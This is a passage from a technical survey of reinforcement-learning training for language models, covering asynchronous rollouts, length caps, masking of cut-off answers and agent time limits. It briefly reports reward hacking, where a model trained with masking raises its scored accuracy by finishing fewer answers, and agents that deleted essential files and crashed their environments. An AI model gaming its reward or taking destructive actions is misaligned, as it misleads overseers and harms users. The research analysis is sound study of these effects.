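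They report that the cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest families of tasks. They also see a connection with the model's remaining failures, many of which involve hundreds of turns or a timeout. On six representative unsolved tasks, T1 used 164 to 473 turns before it timed out, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate on medium tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of terminal work, from 58% to 78%, but on hard tasks only from 30% to 33%.

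All of this could be because cancelling deprived the model of practice on hard tasks, or simply because attempts at hard tasks are more likely both to be cancelled and to fail. Yang and colleagues didn't train a second model without cancellation, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The model didn't learn to stop early. During training, the average attempt grew from 10.4 turns to 20.9 and from about 11,500 tokens to 17,800. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the finished model used 94.4 turns on average, compared with 31.5 before reinforcement learning. Its reward counted the checks an attempt passed, so continuing to work could earn more reward. If the cancellations pushed the model towards shorter attempts, other forces outweighed them. Attempts might have grown even longer without cancellation, but no run tested this.

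*Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports a more reassuring measurement from an asynchronous system. The model writes machine-learning programs, which the system runs to score them, and this can take a long time. A synchronous step took 97.0 minutes on average because it had to wait for the slowest program, while an asynchronous step took 50.8 minutes. Quick tasks, and those whose programs crashed at once, might come up more often in a fixed amount of time, so the developers counted how many training steps each task appeared in. In two representative runs, every task's count was within two steps of the median, and the standard deviation was about 1.6% of the mean in one run and 2.1% in the other.

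The steady-state argument predicts this even count for a system that launches all tasks equally often and lets them finish. Frontis-MA1's workers add each task's group to a queue when it is complete, whereas T1's scheduler cancels the remainder once its batch is full. The two findings are therefore compatible, and asynchrony alone need not make slow tasks underrepresented in the training data. However, the Frontis-MA1 count covers whole runs, so it can't show whether the early batches were skewed. It also counts tasks rather than answers, so it would stay the same if slow answers to a given task were systematically missing.

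Some developers deliberately remove slow answers to the same prompt. In *DARTS*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the longest answers waste computation. They found that the longest answer to a prompt could be more than ten times as long as the average one. The standard deviation within a prompt can still be modest, because a few extreme answers hardly affect it. On some prompts, the right answers were shorter on average than the wrong ones, and the longest answers were often verbose or stuck in a loop. On other, typically harder prompts, the right answers were longer.

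Wang and colleagues' method generates more answers than it needs, then keeps mostly the shortest and a few of the longest, leaving out any that hit the length limit. On a prompt that needs long reasoning, the short answers mostly fail and lower the group's average reward. They argue that each successful long answer in the group then gets a larger advantage, which preserves the model's ability to reason at length.

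This is correct for each answer, but there are also fewer long answers. Take the earlier example, in which the long approach succeeds 70% of the time and the short one 50%, and suppose the method keeps seven short answers and one long one. The long answer's average advantage rises from 0.10 to 0.175. But there is now one long answer in the group, where an unselected group of eight would have had four. With the baseline taken from the kept answers, the push towards the long approach is proportional to

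$$q_L\,q_S\,(p_L-p_S)$$

where $q_L$ and $q_S$ are the shares of long and short answers among those kept, and $p_L$ and $p_S$ are their success rates. The product $q_Lq_S$ falls from 0.25 to about 0.11, so the push is less than half as strong. Its direction doesn't change. Where short answers do better, the push towards them weakens by the same factor.

On this simple account, keeping mostly short answers slows learning about which length works, but doesn't favour short or long answers. This fits Wang and colleagues' claim that training ran up to 1.77 times faster without harming the model's performance. The account assumes that kept answers succeed as often as discarded ones that use the same approach. If the few long answers that are kept are unusually bad examples of long reasoning, the selection can still make the model less likely to reason at length.

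### Carrying unfinished work forward

Partial rollouts, which the system pauses and continues later, let training proceed without waiting for slow answers or discarding them. Moonshot AI used them to train Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from early 2025, and limited how many tokens each rollout could generate per iteration. A long answer therefore reached the trainer several iterations after the model began writing it.

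APRIL pauses the remaining rollouts once enough have finished (256 of 512 in its experiments). If T1's scheduler had worked this way, the 48 slow attempts would have started the next step partly finished, and the scheduler would have needed only 512 new launches to get back to 560. Each step would then launch as many attempts as it completed, so in the long run the trainer would receive the same mix of attempts that the scheduler launched. Yang and colleagues list this kind of continuation as work in progress and say that its benefit to final performance has not yet been established.

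The ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report objects that APRIL still trains on quick rollouts first and defers the slow ones, which usually belong to harder prompts. It argues that the resulting shifts in data difficulty can hinder convergence. The first three batches in the table above show this pattern. ERNIE 5.0's own buffer avoids it by making the trainer wait. APRIL loses no rollouts, however, so the objection concerns only their timing. It would matter most early in training or when the mix of lengths changes quickly.

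APRIL is the only one of these scheduling methods with a detailed published comparison of the trained models. The comparison covers models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on three sets of mathematics problems with both GRPO and DAPO. It pairs each APRIL run with one that waited for all its rollouts, giving twelve pairs. With APRIL, rollout throughput in tokens per second rose by 22.5% on average. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition was higher with APRIL in eight pairs and lower in four, with an average gain of 2.1 percentage points.

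Two pairs account for most of that average. With the 4-billion-parameter model on the DeepMath problems, APRIL was ahead by 8.2 points with GRPO and by 12.8 points with DAPO. The other ten pairs gained only about 0.4 points on average, ranging from 1.6 points worse to 2.6 points better. The test has just 30 problems, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The results are good evidence that carrying work forward did no great harm in these runs, but only weak evidence that it improves accuracy in general.

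The developers also noticed that in several runs that waited for every rollout, answers suddenly became much longer late in training, until all of them hit the 16,384-token limit and accuracy dropped. This never happened with APRIL. If the two DeepMath comparisons involved such runs, APRIL's largest gains would reflect a breakdown in the runs it was compared with.

The developers suggest that slightly old data keeps the model from drifting into endless answers. About 40% of the tokens in a typical step came from rollouts carried over from earlier steps, so a sudden change in the model's behavior would take longer to dominate the data. The same delay could slow a useful increase in reasoning length. The accuracy figures show no sign of this, but they come from a setting where every rollout finished within five versions of the model. Tasks that run for hours would span more versions, and a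 system that also limits the age of rollouts may discard the slow ones it had carried forward.

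## What does a length limit teach when a cut-off answer counts as wrong?

Even a system that carries slow rollouts forward needs a length cap, because some answers would otherwise never end. The simplest rule is to score an answer that hits the cap zero, like any other wrong answer. In the earlier two-approach example, the system lost a fixed 40% of the long runs, but under a cap the chance of losing a run depends on how long the model writes, which training can change.

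### Being right within L tokens

Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SIRI*, use a common form of this rule. An answer earns 1 if its first $L$ tokens contain a correct final result, and 0 otherwise. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward the answer would have earned if allowed to finish, and $|y|$ is its full length, the capped reward is

$$R_L(x,y)=R(x,y)\cdot\mathbf 1[\,|y|\le L\,]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the answer fits and 0 if it doesn't. Averaging over the model's answers to one prompt gives

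$$J_x^{L}=J_x-P(|y|>L\mid x)\cdot q_x$$

Here $J_x$ is the success rate without a cap, and $q_x$ is the share of overlong answers that would have been right. The implied penalty is therefore the chance of running past $L$, multiplied by the chance that the lost answer would have been right. (Wen and colleagues write their objective as the average reward given that the answer fits within $L$. Read literally, that is the success rate among survivors, which doesn't penalise running over. Their reward does.)

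Counting cut-off answers as wrong penalizes only answers that would have been correct. An answer that would be wrong anyway earns zero whether it stops early or runs to the cap, so this reward doesn't discourage rambling in itself. The model also learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every answer hits the cap, because all the advantages are then zero. Wen and colleagues point out that the method needs groups with some correct answers below the cap and some answers above it.

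The penalty can never exceed the share of answers cut off, but that share can be small overall and still large for some prompts. If the cap cuts off 10% of all answers and they all come from a fifth of the prompts, those prompts lose half their answers. In the two-approach example, losing 29% of the long runs was enough to reverse the preference for the better approach.

A cap can also discourage checking. Suppose a model has drafted an answer that is right 60% of the time, and that a check would raise this to 80%. The check takes 2,000 tokens on average, with an exponential distribution, so with $u$ tokens of room left it runs past the cap with probability $e^{-u/2000}$. If the model can't break off the check once it has started, checking pays only when

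$$0.8\,\big(1-e^{-u/2000}\big)>0.6$$

which requires at least 2,773 tokens of room. With a cap of 8,000, the model should check any draft it finishes in the first 5,227 tokens. With a cap of 3,072, it should check only if it finishes the draft within 299 tokens.

Suppose the model can detect when it is running out of room and submit its draft just before the cutoff. Checking then succeeds with probability $0.8(1-e^{-u/2000})+0.6\,e^{-u/2000}$, which is above 0.6 for any amount of room. By this reasoning, a cap discourages deliberation mainly when the model can't stop deliberating in time to submit an answer.

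### Ending and being stopped

The same problem arose in simulated robotics, where researchers commonly reset a robot after a fixed number of steps so that it practises in varied situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two cases. If the robot will face the same time limit in use, the limit is part of the task, and the robot can earn no reward after it. If the limit exists only to make training easier, training should account for the reward the robot could have earned afterwards.

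One experiment compared three agents on a small grid, with a reward of 50 in one corner and a reward of 20 in the opposite corner. Each move reduced the total reward by 1, and every attempt stopped after three steps for all three agents. A standard agent, which treated the stop as a real ending and had no information about the time, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was out of reach. A second agent treated the stop the same way but was told how much time remained, and it learned to stay put when it couldn't reach a goal. A third agent treated the stop as an interruption and learned to head for the goal with the larger reward.

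The third agent used bootstrapping, which replaces the reward missing after the stop with an estimate. The agent keeps an estimate $\hat v(s)$ of the future reward available from each situation $s$. If an attempt is stopped in situation $s'$ after a reward $r$, the learning target is

$$r+\gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. If the task itself has ended, the target is just $r$.

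Applied to a language model with no discount, this would give a cut-off answer the estimated chance that it would have ended up right. The average reward would then be

$$J_x^{L}+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1[\,|y|>L\,]\;\hat v(x,y_{\le L})\big]$$

where $y_{\le L}$ is the text written before the cap. If the estimate is accurate, the second term cancels the penalty and the total is $J_x$, the success rate without a cap. Scoring the answer zero amounts to assuming that it had no chance of success.

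Ordinary GRPO can't bootstrap because it has no network that estimates future reward. Algorithms with such a network can, but they need reliable estimates at the cap. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting situation so that the agent covers enough of the task. On the grid, random starting positions let some attempts begin close to the valuable goal. A language model normally starts every answer from the prompt, so the network gets no training data from beyond token $L$. Its estimate at the cap depends on how well it generalises from answers that finished sooner.

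What an agent learns also depends on whether it knows how much time remains. In simulated attempts of 300 steps, a one-legged hopping robot that was given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining some extra distance. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". It is a good strategy only if the robot doesn't have to keep going afterward. With bootstrapping, a robot trained in attempts of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

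They also note that when the limit never changes, time elapsed is as informative as time remaining. A language model can see everything it has written so far, so in principle it could learn where a fixed cap falls and submit its draft in time. If the cap changes during training, the model can no longer tell from its text how much room is left, unless the prompt includes the limit.

### What happens to answers under a cap

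Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of T1, tracked how often answers hit a 3,072-token cap in *PAEC* while training a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The cap cut off about a tenth of the answers at first, but that share fell quickly and stayed low. They suggest that the cap acts as "an implicit selection pressure against excessively long generations".

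Their reward adds to this pressure. An answer earns 1 if it is correct and a further 0.05 if it ends with a result in the required format, even if the result is wrong. An answer that hits the cap will usually miss this bonus. Suppose seven of eight answers finish but are wrong, and the eighth hits the cap. The rewards differ by only 0.05, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is about 0.017. The cut-off answer's advantage is therefore about $-2.65$, and each of the others gets about $+0.38$. Even on a problem the model can't solve, this group would push it firmly towards finishing.

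The model still improved under the cap. Training with plain GRPO raised its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 17.8% to 30.3% when tested with up to 8,192 tokens. However, Yang, Liu and colleagues didn't train with a higher cap for comparison, and they acknowledge that one might help models that rely on longer reasoning.

The falling share of cut-offs is hard to interpret on its own. It would fall if the model dropped useless repetition or solved problems more directly, but also if it gave up a long approach that works better than the short one. *GlyphBench* (2026) found a similar change on reasoning problems separate from the training tasks. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of answers that hit a 32,000-token limit from 22.55% to 6.54%. Average length fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, while accuracy rose. Training on mathematics or code also reduced cut-offs.

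Choosing a cap that few answers reach can limit the pressure. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) used a cap of 16,000 tokens because fewer than 10% of rollouts exceeded it at the start of training. But more answers may reach the cap as the model learns to write longer ones. Pardo and colleagues saw something like this in robotics, where some standard agents improved as quickly as the time-aware ones at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to agents reaching the time limit more often as they got better at surviving.

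### Comparing caps of different sizes

The cleanest way to test a length limit is to train the same model on the same data with different limits. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) did this as a check on its main experiment. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens increased average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 44.0% to 44.4%. Four of the five scores rose by between 0.2 and 0.9 points, and the other fell by 0.4. The paper concludes that length matters for this model, but a difference this small could be chance, so the higher limit helped little, if at all.

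A very short cap did more damage in *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for controlling robots. Its developers trained the same starting model on the same small dataset with caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and compared the results after 40 updates, when all three runs were close to levelling off. The 4,000-token cap substantially hurt performance on complex reasoning. The 16,000-token cap gave the best results, with only moderately longer answers.

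This experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the cap, because the reward also favoured shorter answers, by an amount that depended on the cap. Answers became shorter in all three runs. The developers chose not to test an even larger cap because it would have made the length reward ineffective.

Caps can also affect how quickly a model learns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits a curve to reward as training uses more computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, gives the curve as

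$$r_C=r_0+\frac{A-r_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is the computation used so far, $r_0$ the starting reward, and $A$ the ceiling that the reward approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the point at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. According to the survey, a longer limit raises the ceiling but makes early learning less efficient.

A short cap can therefore look better in a brief trial but turn out worse in a long run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* nevertheless used 12,288 tokens of reasoning as standard because it made experiments faster, and then confirmed that the fitted curves still predicted results with 32,768.

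A tight cap can also make the weaker of two training methods look better early in training. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) compared GRPO with SDPO, a method in which the model acts as its own teacher and tends to write shorter answers. The main experiments allowed 20,480 tokens, and an additional one allowed only 4,096. Under the 4,096-token cap, SDPO had higher training scores at first, probably because more of its answers finished in time. GRPO later caught up on training score, and it did better on two mathematics competitions throughout training.

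### Raising the cap during training

If short caps reduce the compute needed early in training and long caps raise the performance a model can eventually reach, an obvious plan is to start with a short cap and lengthen it later. DeepScaleR is the best-known example. Luo, Tan and colleagues counted cut-off answers as wrong, and raised the cap from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 after 1,040 updates and to 24,000 after 1,520.

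Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 22.9% to 33% in the first stage, according to the developers' notes in Hugging Face's *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*. A copy of these notes in FriendliAI's *DeepScaleR Overview* gives a further rise to 43% in the second. Luo and colleagues elsewhere report 28.8% for the starting model, so the 22.9% is probably low because of the 8,000-token limit. If so, part of the first-stage gain came from learning to finish within the limit. Wen and colleagues note that answers became much shorter during this stage while accuracy improved.

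Much of DeepScaleR's 18-fold saving in computation comes from doing fewer updates. The estimate of 70,000 processor-hours was for reproducing DeepSeek-R1's training with a limit of at least 32,000 tokens and about 8,000 updates, which is 8.75 hours per update. At that rate, DeepScaleR's first 1,520 updates would have taken 13,300 hours, whereas its whole run took about 3,800. The shorter length limits may account for a factor of about 3.5 or somewhat more, if the updates were otherwise comparable.

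DeepScaleR shows that a model trained under a short cap can improve further under a longer one. It can't show whether the short stage left a lasting habit, because it had no matching run with a long cap from the start.

Wen and colleagues provide more direct evidence on habits. They trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, while varying the cap smoothly between 16,384 and 8,192 tokens in cycles of 640 updates. They always tested with a limit of 16,384, so any shortening in the tests was learned and not caused by cutting answers off at 8,192. The table compares the models before training, when the cap was lowest in the third cycle, and after it had risen again. Each cell gives accuracy and average length in tokens.

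| Model and test | Before training | After tightening to 8,192 | After loosening to 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 28.2%, 12,333 | 40.4%, 7,093 | 43.6%, 10,049 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 82.4%, 4,745 | 87.7%, 2,881 | 88.4%, 4,633 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 38.3%, 11,114 | 41.5%, 6,386 | 45.4%, 9,106 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 90.2%, 3,674 | 93.5%, 2,452 | 93.7%, 3,378 |

After training with the tighter cap, the smaller model's AIME 2024 answers were 42% shorter than before training, even though the test allowed twice as many tokens as the cap. On MATH500, an easier test where the average answer was already well below 8,192 tokens, they were 39% shorter. The model seems to have learned to give shorter answers in general, even to problems where the cap was rarely a constraint.

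Further training with a looser cap largely reversed this. The smaller model's answers became 42% longer on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose by 3.2 points, and 61% longer on MATH500, where it rose by only 0.7. The extra length was therefore much more useful on hard problems. The 7-billion-parameter model followed a similar pattern. No run kept the 8,192-token cap for the same number of updates, so some of these gains may come from the additional training.

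Both models gave short answers after the tight phase but were more accurate than before training. Wen and colleagues argue that tightening the limit mostly removed redundant reasoning. The results also suggest that a model trained only under a short cap will keep writing short answers when users allow longer ones.

### Turns, minutes and context

An agent that works with tools can run out of turns, time or context (the text that the model can take in at once). It can reach some of these limits without thinking for long. Context fills up with command output and documents as well as the model's own reasoning, and the time an attempt takes depends partly on the speed of the machines. Yang and colleagues gave T1 an hour for each attempt, and found that when an attempt ran close to the deadline, the agent was often summarising its own history while the servers generated text more slowly.

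In T1's training, an attempt stopped at a limit can still earn credit. A program checks whatever the agent has built so far, and each check it passes earns one twentieth of a point. T1's attempts grew longer during training, which fits this incentive to keep working, but the growth levelled off after about 60 updates. In experiments with a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model, attempts kept getting longer.

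The benchmark, however, counts a task only if the agent solves it completely. Eleven of T1's failed attempts passed some of the checks, which would have earned credit in training. On the unsolved tasks described earlier, T1 worked for hundreds of turns until time ran out, and only four failures reached the 500-turn limit. Yang and colleagues argue that a larger allowance wouldn't be enough, because the agent also needs to diagnose problems, recover from mistakes and decide when to stop.

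A technical fault can also make attempts run long. In one of their training runs, mismatched settings made the agent fail 98.3% of the time when it tried to write a full summary of its history. The agent kept only a short fragment and repeated work it had already done. The average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more attempts ran out of time. Scoring those attempts zero would have penalised the model for a fault in the software around it.

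Other results suggest that tight limits can hide a lot of ability. Chen (2026) reports in *IterResearch* that a research agent's score rose from 3.5% to 42.5% as the number of tool interactions increased to as many as 2,048. DeepSeek's developers saw continued gains on extremely long tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench 3.0, when they extended the maximum context to a million tokens. However, the training curve in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* doesn't isolate the effect of the longer context, because it joins several successive runs, some of which started from a blend of earlier models.

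Some attempts that stop early should still count as failures. DeepSeek's agents sometimes deleted essential files and crashed their environment, and the developers count such a crash as a failure. Unlike a timeout set only to keep a training cluster busy, the crash is a real ending in Pardo and colleagues' sense, because the same action would also end the work for a user.

Suppose training stops an agent at a fixed context limit and gives no credit for unfinished work. If the agent can tell how much context it has left, it could learn to finish just before the limit, even when more room would have allowed a better result. This would be sensible if the limit were real, but harmful if the user could extend the context or the software could summarise it and continue.

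A training limit is only one possible reason for a deployed model to wrap up early. The model might also be following an instruction to save space, imitating examples of people wrapping up their work, or working from a poor summary of what it had done. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model with different context limits, then give both the same long task with plenty of room in the context. If the copy trained with the shorter limit wrapped up earlier, the training limit would be the likely cause.

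## Is it better to ignore a cut-off answer or to penalise length gradually?

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that introduced a variant of GRPO, argues that scoring every cut-off answer as wrong can punish sound reasoning just for its length. It tests two remedies. Overlong masking leaves cut-off answers out of the update, while a soft length penalty gradually lowers an answer's score as it nears the length cap.

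### DAPO's mask and DAPO's penalty

Masking sets the advantage of a cut-off answer to zero:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{mask}}=\mathbf 1[\,|y_i|\le L\,]\;\hat A_i$$

where $L$ is the cap. The answer's own tokens then become neither more nor less likely. Without the mask, GRPO would make them less likely whenever another answer in the group was right.

The soft penalty is a term that the trainer adds to the reward:

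$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[1mm] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[2mm] -1 & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

DAPO caps answers at $L_{\max}$ = 20,480 tokens and applies a length penalty over the last $L_{\text{cache}}$ = 4,096 of them. Before the penalty, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. A right answer of up to 16,384 tokens keeps its full score, one of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5, and one that ends at the cap scores 0. An answer cut off before it gives a result scores −2.

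Unlike the plain rule, the soft penalty discourages rambling, because a wrong answer scores −2 instead of −1 if it runs to the cap. The penalty is also mild enough that a right answer of any permitted length scores higher than a wrong one.

Inside the penalty zone, however, each extra token lowers the score by 1/4,096 of a point. The check in the earlier example used 2,000 tokens on average and raised the chance of being right from 60% to 80%. Since a right answer scores two points more than a wrong one, the check gains 0.40 points, but the penalty for its length is about 0.49. A check that ends before 16,384 tokens is not penalised, but a model that finished its draft at that point would score higher on average by submitting it unchecked, even with plenty of room for the check.

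DAPO adds its techniques to GRPO one at a time, starting from a 32-billion-parameter base model. Masking cut-off answers raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. A change to the clipping limits then brought it to 38%, the soft length penalty to 41%, and two further changes to 50%. Because the changes were cumulative, these results can't show what the penalty would do on its own. They may not even show the penalty and the mask together. According to the documentation of verl, the training library that DAPO uses, most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without the mask because it overlapped with the penalty. None of the studies below compares the two remedies directly either. Most of them compare masking with scoring cut-off answers as wrong.

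### What masking does to the incentive to finish

The trainer can mask an answer before or after it computes the group baseline. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, write both versions as

$$\hat A_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(\mathcal R)}{\mathrm{std}(\mathcal R)} & |y_i|\le L\\[2mm] 0 & |y_i|>L\end{cases}$$

If the trainer masks first, $\mathcal R$ contains only the rewards of finished answers. If it masks afterwards, $\mathcal R$ contains all the rewards, including a zero for each cut-off answer. In the earlier 50%/70% example, the first case was the survivors' baseline and the second was the mixed treatment.

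Suppose a group has two right answers, two wrong ones and four cut off. Masking the cut-off answers before computing advantages gives each right answer +1 and each wrong one −1. These cancel out, so the group doesn't push the model towards finishing. Masking them afterwards gives about +1.73 and −0.58, which leaves a net push towards finishing. If the cut-off answers count as wrong and aren't masked, they also get −0.58 each, and the push to finish is twice as strong.

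More generally, suppose the model changes how often it finishes but not how often its finished answers are right. Masking cut-off answers after computing the baseline then multiplies the push to finish by the share of answers cut off. Half of the push remains in the example, but only a tenth would remain if one answer in ten hit the cap.

He et al. compared the three treatments on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a cap of 8,000 tokens. The main training run at this length used no mask, and the cap initially cut off about 40% of answers.

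| Treatment of cut-off answers | Share cut off | Accuracy of finished answers | Accuracy of all training answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | Fell sharply | Fell sharply, then rose slightly | Rose |
| Mask after the baseline | Between the other two | Fell sharply early on | Rose |
| Mask before the baseline | Rose steadily | Kept rising | Fell |

Overall accuracy is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. When cut-offs counted as wrong, most of the gain in the first 100 updates came from finishing more often. Accuracy among finished answers probably fell because hurried answers and answers to harder problems now finished too. With masking before the baseline, accuracy among finished answers rose while the model finished less often. He and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model improves its score without doing the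 intended task better.

When He and colleagues tested the models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, enough for nearly every answer to finish, all three had the same accuracy on AIME 2024. The model trained without a mask used fewer tokens, so they left masking out of their final method. They also compared training that began with an 8,000-token limit and moved to 16,000 with training at 16,000 throughout, a comparison DeepScaleR lacked. Both runs levelled off at about 60% on AIME 2024, so the 8,000-token stage, which punished long answers, did no visible lasting harm to accuracy, at least on this test.

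### The case against masking

The blogger kalomaze argues in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* that masking creates a mismatch between training and use, because users see the long answers that training ignores. The post's central objection is that masking "does not induce pressure."

For an unsure model, the problem is worse than a lack of pressure. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a question produce a draft with a 90% chance of being right, and half produce one with a 20% chance. The model submits all the strong drafts and half of the weak ones, and keeps writing on the other weak ones until it hits the length cap. It is then right in half of all its attempts, but in two thirds of the finished ones.

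A masked attempt has an advantage of zero, so training favours submitting a draft only if its chance of being right is above the baseline. The baseline is 67% if the trainer masks cut-off attempts before computing it and 50% if masking comes afterwards. The weak drafts' chances are below both, so either kind of masking teaches the model to keep writing until the cap when it can tell that a draft is weak. But if a cut-off counts as wrong, training favours submitting any draft that has a chance of being right.

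kalomaze also points out that harder problems usually need longer reasoning, so a mask removes more of the training signal from hard problems. The post cites Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. Its developers considered masking essential for stability, but then found that test results got worse while training reward rose. They reported that larger batches fixed this. kalomaze reads their graphs differently, as showing that some runs with larger batches were merely declining later, but concedes that too many other factors differed to blame the mask.

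The post's last complaint is that DAPO computes the baseline before it masks cut-off answers, so these answers affect the other answers' advantages even though the model never learns from them directly. kalomaze considers this a second bias, with unpredictable results. It does make the objective harder to describe, as the earlier analysis of the mixed treatment showed. But leaving cut-off answers in the baseline also preserves some of the pressure to finish, and an experiment suggests that this matters a great deal.

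Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, studied Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the baseline. They proved that an accurate critic trained only on finished answers acts like the survivors' baseline and gives the model no direct reason to finish. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a cap of 32,768 tokens. When they masked cut-off answers for both networks, scores among finished answers rose, but the share of cut-off answers approached 100%. In a mathematics run, the same masking also led to more cut-offs and lower overall reward.

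Masking cut-off answers in the model's update but not the critic's gave the best overall score of the three arrangements. It was also the most stable, although cut-offs spiked and reward dropped near update 160. With no masking, reward collapsed repeatedly. These results count against kalomaze's advice to keep cut-off answers in training as failures, at least for PPO.

The result may not carry over to GRPO. A critic estimates the chance of success at each point in an answer, so it can set a low baseline for a weak draft, and submitting that draft can then have a positive advantage. GRPO uses the same baseline for every answer to a prompt, so it can't lower the baseline for a weak draft.

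### Why the size of the cap matters

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, from Nvidia (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), provides the most systematic comparison. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in stages, with answers capped at 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and then 32,000 tokens. At each stage they compared masking cut-off answers with penalising them, and started the next stage from the better model. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where the cap initially cut off about 30% of answers. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained without masking did better.

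They tested the two final models with limits of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens per answer. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics competitions and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

| Test | 32K, masking | 32K, no masking | 64K, masking | 64K, no masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
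| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 48.7% |

The model trained without masking scores higher in all eight comparisons, though most of the gaps are small. Liu, Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 could be chance. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens helped the masked model slightly more on three of the four tests, but it didn't catch up on any. The unmasked model could therefore still use the higher limit, despite being penalised for cut-offs at 32,000 tokens in training.

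These results conflict with those of He and colleagues, who found no benefit from masking at 8,000 tokens. Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit in their run to the large share of answers cut off by the cap. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share was even larger in He and colleagues' Skywork run. The two teams also started from different models and used different training problems, and either difference could have affected the results.

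A more likely reason that masking helps less as the cap rises is that the kind of answer being cut off changes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with caps between 8,000 and 20,000 tokens. As in Nvidia's experiments, masking helped substantially at 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000. Many of the answers cut off at 20,000 tokens were repetitive or failing to end, while more of those cut off at 8,000 were extended reasoning that had run out of room.

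This fits the implied penalty from the previous section, which depends on how many of the cut-off answers would have been right. Under a tight cap, many would have been, so scoring them as wrong distorts the objective, and masking them avoids some of that distortion. Most answers cut off by a loose cap are endless repetition, which training should discourage, and masking them removes the penalty for it.

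Liu, Liu and colleagues also report evidence for masking from training the version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions. Without masking, a growing share of the cut-off answers were repetitive ones that couldn't end. With masking, this share fell and stayed low. They suggest that masking helps the model distinguish a finished answer from an interrupted one. But the share would also fall if masking led to more cut-offs of other kinds, as it did in one of the Skywork runs, so the result doesn't show that the model rambled less overall.

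Masking can also leave the trainer with too little data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning problems, describes a run in which many good answers routinely hit the cap. The mask discarded most of the batch and left too few answers in each group for their rewards to differ. Training stalled, and nothing in the loss revealed the cause. Raising the cap solved the problem.

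If a cap cuts off three quarters of all answers and half of the rest are right, only 41% of groups of eight contain both a right answer and a finished wrong one. If training masks cut-off answers before computing the baseline, the model learns nothing from the other 59%. Counting cut-offs as wrong makes 66% of groups useful. If no answers were cut off and half were right, more than 99% of groups would be useful.

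A compromise is to mask only some of the cut-off answers. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on models that write code, masks an answer only if it reached the cap, wasn't incorrect, and didn't end in repetition. The method checks for repetition by comparing the last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. It then masks only a set proportion of the answers that meet all three conditions.

Masking more of the cut-off answers made answers grow longer faster and settle closer to the cap, though masking 30% affected growth almost as much as masking all of them. Masking more also reduced the variety of answers. With full masking, performance peaked sooner and then declined rapidly. Selective masking was more stable than full masking or none, and performed better in the end.

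### Agents that run out of time

The case for masking is different when a model works with tools. *DeepSWE* (2025), by Together AI and the Agentica project, describes a coding agent trained by fixing bugs in real software. Its developers use "compact filtering", which masks any attempt that reaches the maximum context, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute time limit.

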